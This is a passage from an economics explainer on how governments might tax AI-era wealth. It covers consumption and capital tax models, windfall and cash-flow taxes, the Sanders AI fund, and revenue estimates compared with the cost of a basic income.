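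If the first reason is stronger, the best tax eventually falls to zero, but a wealth tax can take centuries to drop below 1%. In Chamley's model, which caps the tax rate, the tax can stay at the cap forever if the second reason is stronger and the government has enough debt.

Economists measure this reaction with the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, which is below one when the second reason is stronger. Korinek and Lockwood call that the empirically most relevant case, and it fits the finding that Norwegian households saved more when they owed more wealth tax. So the best policy in the models behind the most famous argument against taxing capital is probably to tax it.

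Chari, Nicolini and Teles (2018), in *Optimal Capital Taxation Revisited*, reply that a government with the taxes commonly used in practice should never distort the accumulation of capital. Barro and Chari (2024), in *Taxation of Capital*, trace the disagreement to the models' assumption that a government must keep its promises about the future but inherits none from the past. Such a government seizes the wealth that exists at the start, either directly or through later taxes. Sanchirico (2020), in *Why the Optimal Long-Run Tax Rate on Capital is Zero…or Very High*, argues that both extreme answers come from an oddity in the mathematics of infinity and matter little for real tax policy. That seems right for AI, since no legislature can bind its successors for centuries.

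Some of the other assumptions would fail just when AI made taxing capital an urgent question. Korinek and Lockwood's proof that a tax on the normal return makes everyone worse off assumes that people's relative earning power stays fixed and that they can borrow freely. If AI put accountants out of work but not plumbers, their relative earning power would change, and few banks would lend to the unemployed accountants. The optimal tax on capital can also be positive in models with incomplete insurance or overlapping generations.

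### Why consumption comes first

Korinek and Lockwood divide the arrival of powerful AI into two stages. In the first, AI replaces much human work but people still do the consuming. The government's problem is that wages become a poor tax base. In their model, the most it can collect from taxing wages, as a share of output, is

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)),

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people cut their hours when they keep less of their pay. With ε at 0.5, the maximum is 46% of output when workers receive 60% of income, 18% when they receive 20%, and 5% when they receive 5%. Wages could still rise in dollars if output grew fast enough.

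They recommend a tax on consumption instead. With a 25% consumption tax, $125 buys $100 of goods, so every dollar loses a fifth of its purchasing power. The loss is the same whether people spend this year or in thirty years, so the tax gives them no reason to save less. Introducing it has the same effect as a 20% tax on wages plus a one-time 20% levy on existing wealth, though few voters would recognise it as partly a tax on wealth.

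Without wages, a consumption tax can't discourage work either. In the model, a government could keep raising the rate and paying the revenue out equally until everyone consumed the same amount, without harming investment. Real governments would reach limits much earlier, because people evade high taxes and produce more for themselves at home. If a government reaches those limits, Korinek and Lockwood also favour some tax on the normal return, because a small tax of this kind moves money from rich to poor while hardly changing how much people save.

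They calculate that a flat consumption tax of about 37.5% could replace all American taxes and raise the same revenue. A government could make the tax progressive by taxing each person's income minus net savings at rising rates. Taxes on tokens or robot services would fit this plan if they applied to households and exempted businesses.

A consumption tax collects little each year from founders who hardly spend. If a founder with $20 billion spends $100 million a year, a 25% consumption tax collects $20 million of that, or 0.1% of the fortune. A 2% wealth tax would collect $400 million. In the model, the consumption tax only delays the revenue, because somebody eventually spends the money. In practice, that may not happen until a grandchild spends it in 2090, and the government would have to borrow until then.

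Weinzierl (2025), in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, also expects consumption taxes to grow, but thinks this would be a fairly ordinary change because most rich countries already have a value added tax. Weinzierl worries more about people who lose their jobs, and would consider subsidising work instead of relying on a basic income.

### Harvesting 4% a year

In Korinek and Lockwood's second stage, almost nobody spends AI income on consumption. AI systems might run companies and put nearly all the proceeds into more chips and power plants, or a few human owners might already have everything they want and reinvest the rest. A consumption tax would raise little in either case, so the government has to tax capital, including its normal return.

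The model has one AI entity that owns all the capital and one representative person who lives entirely on tax revenue. Each year the AI spends part of its resources on its own goals, which the government can't tax. Call what remains of each dollar of capital, including the dollar itself, R. From a capital stock K, a tax at rate τ gives people τRK to consume this year and leaves (1 − τ)RK to grow. A higher rate gives people a larger share every year, but the capital lost also accumulates every year. The rate that balances the two is

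τ = 1 − β,

where β is the human discount factor, meaning how much a benefit next year counts compared with the same benefit now. If people value next year's benefit at 96% of this year's, the best rate is 4%.

The formula leaves out the AI's productivity because the model assumes that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. Faster growth makes waiting more rewarding, but it also makes people richer later, when they will need the money less. Under this assumption, the two effects cancel. If people care more about avoiding a steep rise from poor years to rich ones, they should take more now. With an intertemporal elasticity of 0.5 and R at 1.2, the best rate is 1 − √(0.96/1.2), or about 11%.

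Both rates, like a wealth tax, take a much larger share of the yearly return than of the capital. The table starts with $100 of capital that grows to $120 before tax.

| | 4% rate | 11% rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tax in the first year | $4.80 | $12.70 |
| Share of that year's $20 return | 24% | 63% |
| Yearly growth of capital after tax | 15% | 7% |

The higher rate gives people more for the first fourteen years, and the lower rate gives them more every year after that. The right choice depends on how much the present generation needs the money, which productivity data can't measure.

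The 4% figure is a useful illustration but a weak guide to policy, because the model assumes the AI spends the same share of its resources on its own goals whatever the tax rate. Investment therefore falls by exactly the amount of the tax. An owner who responded by moving capital beyond the tax's reach would reduce investment further.

Weinzierl is less worried about lost investment if humans still control the AI, because that world would be extremely rich. Most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits despite the theory against taxing capital, and Weinzierl thinks they do so partly because taxing owners makes the economic system more legitimate. That benefit could outweigh a good deal of lost growth. If humans don't control the AI, Weinzierl asks why the AI would let humans tax it at all. Korinek and Lockwood's model doesn't address this question, because it assumes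 that the government can collect the tax.

Their formula has a more immediate use for charities. They suggest that a non-profit running powerful AI for humanity's benefit should spend a share 1 − β of its resources on people each year. If that share were 4%, the OpenAI Foundation would spend about $6.7 billion a year, compared with the $41 million it gave in 2025, though it could not easily sell enough stock to do so.

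### Does the income go to software or hardware?

Growiec and colleagues reach a different conclusion about what to tax. They expect the share of income earned by AI software to shrink towards zero and the share earned by physical capital, such as chips and robots, to grow towards 100%. A company can copy a model onto every chip it owns, but each chip has to be built. Once software is plentiful, hardware limits how much the economy can produce, so the owners of hardware receive most of the income.

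In a simple version of their equations, suppose hardware and software each start with half of the income. If software then becomes four times as plentiful while hardware stays the same, output rises by 60% and hardware's share of income rises to 80%. Software's total income falls by more than a third.

On this view, a token tax works best early, while AI income is concentrated in a few companies, but later there is almost nothing left for it to tax. Growiec and colleagues expect taxes on hardware to last longer. They also discuss a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which governments would auction permits to build compute and robots, then pay the proceeds to citizens. Permits are harder to evade than an income tax because companies pay before they build.

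The forecast depends on software continuing to outgrow hardware. If both grow at the same pace, as the paper assumes elsewhere for the long run, the shares in this example stop changing and software keeps part of the income. An AI company with few competitors could also charge much more than the formula implies. If some essential jobs still need people, their wages keep a lasting share of income, but the software share still fades.

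Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave saving decisions out of their framework, so their results show how taxes would affect inequality but not how much investment they would deter. This explains much of the apparent conflict with Korinek and Lockwood, who advise against compute taxes in the first stage because such taxes would reduce investment. Growiec and colleagues would prefer to give every citizen a capital stake they can't sell, partly because owners of taxed capital have a reason to hide it or send it abroad.

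### A worldwide tax on capital

Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay written with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argues that a highly progressive worldwide tax on capital, or at least on capital income, will be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme. In the past, the rich could not pull ahead indefinitely just by investing, because each extra machine was worth less when there weren't enough workers to run it. Returns therefore fell and wages rose. If robots can run the machines and build more of them, a shortage of workers will no longer lower returns, and the people who start richest and save most will eventually own nearly everything.

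Trammell and Patel admit that their tax would do more harm than capital taxes do now. Today, lower saving eventually leaves an economy smaller, but better technology keeps it growing. In an automated economy, capital would drive growth, so lower saving would slow it. If capital earned 20% a year and its owners reinvested everything, the economy would grow about 38-fold in twenty years. If a tax took a quarter of the return and people consumed the proceeds, it would grow about 16-fold. The economist Tom Holden, quoted by Tyler Cowen in Marginal Revolution's *Taxation in a strong AI world* (2026), concludes that capital taxes become less desirable as labour's share falls. Cowen would rather tax expensive homes, luxury goods and health care.

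Trammell and Patel accept that a flat consumption tax, paid out equally, would avoid this damage in a simple automated economy. They still prefer taxing capital because they want to spread ownership and the power that comes with it, and a flat consumption tax wouldn't. They also worry that the rich would postpone spending until a friendlier government cut the rate. They find inheritance taxes especially promising. About half of what people leave behind is money they had expected to live long enough to spend, so taxing it discourages saving less than other taxes on capital do.

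Taxing land and other natural resources would avoid both slower growth and capital flight, but these resources earn only about 5% of world income. They are a useful tax base but too small to contain the inequality that Trammell and Patel predict.

They think the tax has to be worldwide because automation makes capital more mobile. If investors have equal amounts in two countries and start putting all their returns into the one with lower taxes, that country will have twice as much capital as the other after around a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return. A tax haven could then outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

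Albrecht (2026) objects in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that even a worldwide tax agreement would not protect workers, because savers can escape the tax by spending their money instead of investing it. Suppose savers insist on a 4% return after tax. With a 50% tax, businesses stop buying machines that earn less than 8% before tax. If the stock of machines shrinks steadily from $100 billion to $80 billion as the required return rises from 4% to 8%, the government collects $3.2 billion a year. But annual wages fall by about $3.6 billion, so workers are slightly worse off even if they receive all the revenue.

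This argument is strong as long as people still earn wages, and Albrecht expects them to keep doing so. Wages disappear only if machines can replace people perfectly or capital keeps accumulating forever. Rapid progress makes endless accumulation harder, because a chip that loses 30% of its value each year has to earn 33% to give its owner a 3% return.

But the argument assumes that savers won't accept a return below a fixed minimum, and Albrecht concedes that this may be false. A founder who keeps shares for their voting rights, or because they have nothing left to buy, may keep investing at a lower return. The argument also concerns wages, so it weakens as wages shrink. Holden's worry about slower growth then becomes the main objection.

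### Rent or reward for risk?

If most of the return to AI companies is rent, none of these effects need be large. Korinek and Lockwood list possible sources of rent in AI, including unique datasets, radio spectrum, land, and monopoly profits. A chipmaker with hardly any rivals may also earn rent, and taxing that rent would not have the same effect as taxing every chip. Trammell and Patel point out that the developers of past technologies usually captured less of the profit than the owners of the inputs those technologies needed, so the largest rents may not go to the AI laboratories.

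However, a huge gain may be compensation for risk rather than rent. Suppose investors put $1 billion into each of ten AI laboratories and need to double their money on average over five years to make the risk worthwhile. Nine fail, and the tenth is worth $20 billion. Its backers have made twenty times their money, but across all ten laboratories, investors have only doubled their $10 billion, which is the normal return. A 30% windfall tax on anything above double the money invested in each laboratory would take $5.4 billion from the winner. That would leave the investors as a group with $14.6 billion instead of the $20 billion they needed, so they would not have invested if they had expected the tax.

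If each laboratory really had a one-in-five chance of success, the ten would be worth $40 billion on average, and half of that would be rent. A tax office looking at one successful $20 billion laboratory can't tell which odds the laboratory faced. Nobody knows the odds before the winner emerges. Afterwards, the gain is easy to measure, but the failed laboratories that would help show the odds have closed, and people tend to remember success as more likely than it was.

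Competition makes the question even harder to answer. If five laboratories each have an equal chance of winning profits worth $1 trillion today, each could justify spending up to $200 billion. If they all do, the winner appears to have made $800 billion, but the five together have made no net profit, and so no rent. A tax on the winner's profits would make each laboratory spend less, but the public might not lose much, because some of that spending only duplicates what rivals are doing.

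A tax may also affect founders and late investors differently. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which suggests that they would have started the company for a much smaller fortune, although they may also value choosing where the money goes. A tax on most of their gain might have done little to deter them. A pension fund that buys shares at the listing price has no similar surplus to give up, because it has already paid for the profits that everyone expects.

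With a cash-flow tax, the government does not have to guess the odds. It refunds a fixed share of every company's investment and takes the same share of the returns. At 30%, it would pay $3 billion towards the ten laboratories and receive $6 billion from the winner. The investors would put in $7 billion and get back $14 billion, still doubling their money. If two laboratories succeeded, the government would receive $12 billion for the same $3 billion, which would give it 30% of the rent.

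The drawback is that the government must pay companies that fail, including some that exaggerate their costs. US corporate tax does only part of this, because its immediate deductions are worth nothing to a company that closes without making a profit. It also lets companies deduct interest, within limits. Korinek and Lockwood note that combining fast deductions with deductible interest can turn the tax on debt-financed investment into a subsidy. Congress could therefore end the interest deduction and keep the immediate one without taxing the normal return on a data centre built with borrowed money.

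## How much redistribution could these taxes pay for?

Senator Bernie Sanders's AI fund is the largest of the plans to pay the public out of AI wealth. His office values it at $7 trillion, so a 5% payout would come to $350 billion a year, or a little over $1,000 for each of the roughly 340 million people in the United States.

A basic income is a regular cash payment that people receive whether or not they work. Paying $1,000 a month to each of the country's roughly 270 million adults would cost $3.24 trillion a year, more than nine times the fund's payout. If the fund paid only adults, each would get about $108 a month. The fund would need about $65 trillion to cover the full cost by paying out 5% a year, but the Sanders estimate implies that the companies subject to the tax are worth $14 trillion in total.

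Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) estimate in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* that a slightly larger payment of $15,000 a year per person, including children, would cost more than $5 trillion a year. That is nearly as much as the federal government now spends on everything except defence and interest.

Some supporters of a basic income would cancel existing benefits to help pay for it. But $15,000 is less than two-thirds of the average Social Security retirement benefit, so many pensioners would lose money. Dynan and colleagues also cite Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein's finding that a basic income would send much more of the money to middle-income households than existing programmes. Either the people who now receive benefits would get less, or total spending would have to rise a great deal.

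### Four taxes in one year

The table below applies moderate versions of four taxes to 2026. It puts billionaires' wealth at $8.75 trillion, the amount 989 Americans held on May 25 according to *Top 10 Countries With The Most Billionaires Worldwide, May 2026* (Fadhlurrahman, 2026). That is probably a little low by now, since the 400 richest alone had $8 trillion by September, according to *8 Austin billionaires land on Forbes' 2026 list of richest Americans* (CultureMap Austin, 2026). The $14 trillion for AI companies comes from the Sanders estimate and includes chipmakers and data centres. For data centre spending, the table uses the $700 billion a year that Senator Wyden's staff cite. The $150 billion of AI sales is a round assumption, because the big technology companies don't report those sales separately.

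The table's estimate of wealth tax avoidance is based on an assumption in *How Much Revenue Would Senator Sanders' Wealth Tax Proposal Really Raise?*, a Tax Foundation article by Watson and Durante. Under that assumption, a 2% tax loses about 15% of its base. For the other three taxes, the table uses a loss of 20%, which is a guess. Companies could avoid these taxes by moving data centres abroad, for example, or by arguing that part of their business isn't AI.

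| Tax | Base | With no avoidance | After avoidance | If share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% a year on billionaires' wealth | $8.75 trillion | $175 billion | $149 billion | $74 billion |
| One-time 5% equity tax, with 5% of the fund paid out each year | $14 trillion | $35 billion | $28 billion | $14 billion |
| 10% surcharge on AI sales | $150 billion | $15 billion | $12 billion | $12 billion |
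| 5% tax on data centre spending | $700 billion | $35 billion | $28 billion | $28 billion |
| Total | | $260 billion | $217 billion | $128 billion |

The $217 billion would give each adult $67 a month, about 7% of a $1,000 monthly payment. If share prices halved, the payment would be $40 a month.

More than two-thirds of the money comes from the wealth tax, which also applies to fortunes made in retail, oil and banking. The three taxes aimed at AI together raise only $68 billion, and even that is slightly too high, since each tax shrinks the base of the others. The last column also assumes that companies would keep building data centres at the same pace after a crash. They would probably build fewer, because they pay for many of them by selling shares and borrowing. If data centre spending also halved, the total would fall to $114 billion.

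Much higher rates would raise more, but not enough. Besides the AI fund, Sanders has proposed a 5% annual tax on billionaires' wealth. In a letter about the plan, Saez and Zucman (2026) estimate that it would raise $368.5 billion in a year, or $4.4 trillion over a decade, assuming 10% avoidance. Watson and Durante's assumption implies 33% avoidance, which would reduce the ten-year total to about $3.3 trillion. They also cite the tax scholar Kyle Pomerleau, who projects about $2.3 trillion.

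Saez and Zucman defend the 10% figure by arguing that officials could audit all of the roughly 1,000 taxpayers and that Americans would owe the tax even if they moved abroad. Watson and Durante reply that a 5% tax takes the whole return on an asset that earns 5%, which gives its owner a very strong reason to avoid the tax. The 10% figure seems plausible for a founder with listed shares but optimistic for someone whose fortune is in private companies and property.

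Even on Saez and Zucman's assumption, the two Sanders plans together would cover less than a fifth of the cost of a basic income. If half of billionaires' wealth is in AI companies, transferring half of those shares to the fund would cut billionaires' wealth by a quarter and reduce wealth tax revenue to about $276 billion. Adding the fund's $350 billion brings the total to $626 billion.

### Market value is not yearly income

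If the government confiscated all $8.75 trillion from American billionaires, it could pay the basic income for about two years and eight months. The fortunes sound large enough to pay for almost anything because people compare a stock of wealth with a yearly cost. To raise the full amount, the government would have to sell the shares at today's prices, which would be hard because the richest potential buyers in the country would have no money left.

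A company's market value reflects profits that investors expect over decades. An AI company worth $1 trillion might earn $20 billion a year. A fund with half the shares would have a claim on $10 billion of that profit, but a 5% payout on its stake would be $25 billion, more than the company's entire profit.

Without selling shares, the fund could pay out only the dividends it receives. If AI companies paid dividends worth 0.5% of their market value, that would be $35 billion a year, or about $100 per person. Selling 5% of its remaining shares each year would allow larger payments, but if share prices only kept up with inflation, those payments would fall from $350 billion to $210 billion a year after ten years, in today's money.

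A crash would cut the payments much faster. Saez and Zucman report that American billionaires' wealth rose from $3.5 trillion in 2019 to $8.2 trillion at the end of 2025. The 5% wealth tax would have raised about $159 billion on the 2019 figure, instead of $368.5 billion. A government that commits to spending the larger amount is assuming that share prices won't fall back to where they were in 2019.

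Sanders's bill in the U.S. Senate lists the recent dividends of Alaska's oil fund, which paid each Alaskan $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. Alaska's politicians set the amount each year, so these swings have as much to do with the state budget as with investment returns. Still, people could not rely on such a payment to cover their rent, since it fell by 60% in 2023 alone.

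Sanders's fund would base each payment on its average value over the year. A longer average would make payments steadier, but the fund would have to sell a larger share of its holdings when prices are low. Suppose the fund is worth $7 trillion for four years and then falls to $3.5 trillion. With a five-year average, the payment drops only from $350 billion to $315 billion, but that is 9% of what the fund then has, up from 5% before the fall. If prices don't recover, the fund will have given up part of its future income to delay the larger cut in payments by a few years.

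### Jobs may go before the money comes

Employers send payroll tax to the government every payday. When one dismisses a worker who earned $70,000, the government loses about $10,700 a year in payroll tax, plus the worker's income tax. The AI company that gains the business may owe no corporate income tax for years because of its past losses and its deductions for equipment, and its founders can put off tax on their gains until they sell their shares.

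The government would have to borrow in the meantime. If it spent $100 billion a year on displaced workers from 2028 and the new taxes raised nothing until 2033, it would owe about $540 billion by then, assuming 4% interest. Interest on that debt would cost about $22 billion a year.

A surcharge on AI sales could raise money within months, but it is the smallest item in the table. The wealth tax is the largest, and opponents would immediately challenge it in court. If the Supreme Court struck it down after three years, the government would owe nearly $450 billion in refunds, plus interest, and would probably have already spent the money.

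### AI growth and the federal debt

AI could also raise revenue without any new tax, because a larger economy produces more income to tax. Dynan and colleagues studied this with four illustrative scenarios for the next thirty years. They started from the official projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, then added faster productivity growth. They did not say how likely each scenario was.

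| Scenario | Extra GDP after 30 years | Who gets the extra income | Cut in debt, in points of GDP | Debt in 2056 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 16% | Everyone, in proportion | 39 | 136% |
| Inequality grows | 16% | Richest fifth | 49 | 126% |
| Jobs go and new ones appear | 16% | Richest fifth | 49 | 126% |
| Capital takes the gains | 35% | Owners of capital in the richest fifth | 49 | 126% |
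| Same growth, taxed at 25.9% | 35% | Richest fifth, from work and capital | 94 | 81% |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay an average of 25.9% of their income in federal tax, compared with 20.6% for all households.

The fourth scenario has twice the extra productivity growth of the second, yet it reduces debt by the same amount, because the researchers assume the government collects only 15% of the additional capital income. They estimate that income from new investments that earn only a normal return is taxed at about 10%. Income from older assets and unusually high profits is taxed at about 28%, counting the 21% corporate tax and a light tax on shareholders' gains. Averaging the two rates gives 19%, which the researchers lower to 15% to account for evasion.

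If the richest fifth earned the extra income from work as well as capital and paid their usual 25.9%, debt would fall to 81% of GDP, below today's level. Congress could get the same result by taxing the capital income at that rate, if the higher tax did not slow growth. Dynan and colleagues expect it to slow growth somewhat, so the 94-point cut in debt is an upper estimate for such a reform.

As capital income grows, the difference between 15% and 25.9% would grow too, reaching about 2.8% of GDP a year by 2056, or roughly $870 billion in an economy of today's size. That is four times the total in the first table, but only about a quarter of the cost of the basic income. If Congress spent this revenue on a basic income, it would no longer reduce the debt.

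The same problem affects the smaller improvements that need no new tax. In the first scenario, only two of the 39 points come from higher revenue relative to GDP. Another seven come mainly from existing debt shrinking relative to a larger economy. The other 30 come from federal spending growing more slowly than the economy. Pensions already in payment, for example, rise only with prices. Congress has usually let most other spending keep pace with GDP, so Dynan and colleagues warn that the improvement may be partly illusory. A large new redistribution programme would cancel it completely.

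Other forecasts look at shorter periods and differ mainly in how they treat unemployment. In the Budget Lab at Yale's most optimistic case, productivity grows quickly without mass unemployment and debt levels off as a share of the economy, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). The think tank Third Way notes that Yale's estimated cut in the deficit shrinks from 1.6% of GDP to 0.8% once the model includes job losses. Bove's *AI’s $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (2026) describes a study by economists at Brookings and the Federal Reserve, which similarly found that AI might reduce deficits by $2.2 trillion by 2036, but that the resulting disruption could cancel more than half of that.

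### What the money could cover

Helping people who lose their jobs costs far less than paying everyone. In the third scenario, about 3 million people are out of work because of AI at any given time. Giving each of them $20,000 a year in training and support would cost $60 billion a year. In the fourth scenario, the number eventually reaches about 10 million. The table compares several proposals with the revenue the four taxes might raise, which is $217 billion, or $128 billion after a crash.

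| Proposal | Yearly cost | Would $217 billion cover it? | Would $128 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 investment account for each newborn | $36 billion | Yes | Yes |
| $20,000 of training and support for 3 million people | $60 billion | Yes | Yes |
| The same for 10 million people | $200 billion | Just | No |
| $1,000 a year for every resident | $340 billion | No | No |
| A $40,000 public job for 10 million people | $400 billion | No | No |
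| $1,000 a month for every adult | $3.24 trillion | No | No |

Even if a programme is affordable, it may not work well. American training schemes have a mixed record, though Dynan and colleagues cite good results for those that prepare people for specific industries with local vacancies. They also discuss wage insurance, which pays workers part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. A federal programme for workers over 50 who lost jobs to foreign trade used to pay half the difference for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. Someone whose pay fell from $70,000 to $50,000 would have reached that limit after one year. Studies found that the programme got people back to work sooner without noticeably lowering their later earnings.

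Dynan and colleagues suggest starting such programmes on a small scale now, or passing a law that starts them automatically if unemployment stays above a certain level. Both ideas seem sensible, since much of the American debate about workers who lost jobs to Chinese imports came only after the damage was entrenched. Similarly, they suggest that a public wealth fund could buy a modest number of shares now and more if capital's share of national income rose.

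A one-time tax is better suited to a one-time benefit than to monthly payments. The 5% equity tax in the first table would create a fund worth $560 billion after avoidance, enough to give every resident a one-time grant of about $1,600 in shares. California's proposed tax, which Boll and colleagues thought could raise about $100 billion, would have paid each adult in the state $1,000 a month for just over three months.

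A basic income needs a much broader tax. American households consume roughly $21 trillion a year, so an extra tax of about 15% on all of it would raise the $3.24 trillion. Someone who spent $40,000 would pay about $6,200 and get $12,000 back, while someone who spent $200,000 would pay about $31,000 and get the same $12,000. Most people who spent less than about $78,000 would gain. Much less than $3.24 trillion would therefore move from richer to poorer people. Governments exempt many things, however, and exempting a third of consumption would raise the extra tax to about 23%.

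Growiec and colleagues would rather pay for a basic income with taxes on capital, or give people capital directly. Paying for it with capital taxes becomes easier as automation increases capital's share of income. The $3.24 trillion is a little over a tenth of GDP. Raising that much would take an additional 42% of capital income if capital earned a quarter of GDP, but about 18% if it earned 60%. A government that introduced the payment before much automation would need the higher rate, which could damage investment.

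Congress could start with the taxes it already has. Zachary Liscow calculates that these reach about 60% of the inflation-adjusted economic income of even the richest 0.1%. Dynan and colleagues summarise his proposals to raise the top income tax rate and the corporate rate, and to end the rule that erases unrealised gains for tax purposes when the owner dies. These changes would not require officials to value private companies every year or the Supreme Court to approve a wealth tax. Gordon and Patel warn that a narrow AI tax could create a "fiscal illusion" that Congress had dealt with the problem.

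A broad tax also protects the government if it is wrong about who will profit from AI. If competition pushes the price of AI down almost to its cost, an insurer can still replace its claims staff with AI, but the gains go to the insurer's shareholders and customers. AI shares would fall as people lost their jobs, so a fund that held only those shares would pay out least when people most needed the money. A tax on all capital income or consumption would still collect some of the gains. The best financial argument for having a fund is that it would grow as jobs disappeared if a few AI companies kept most of the profit instead.
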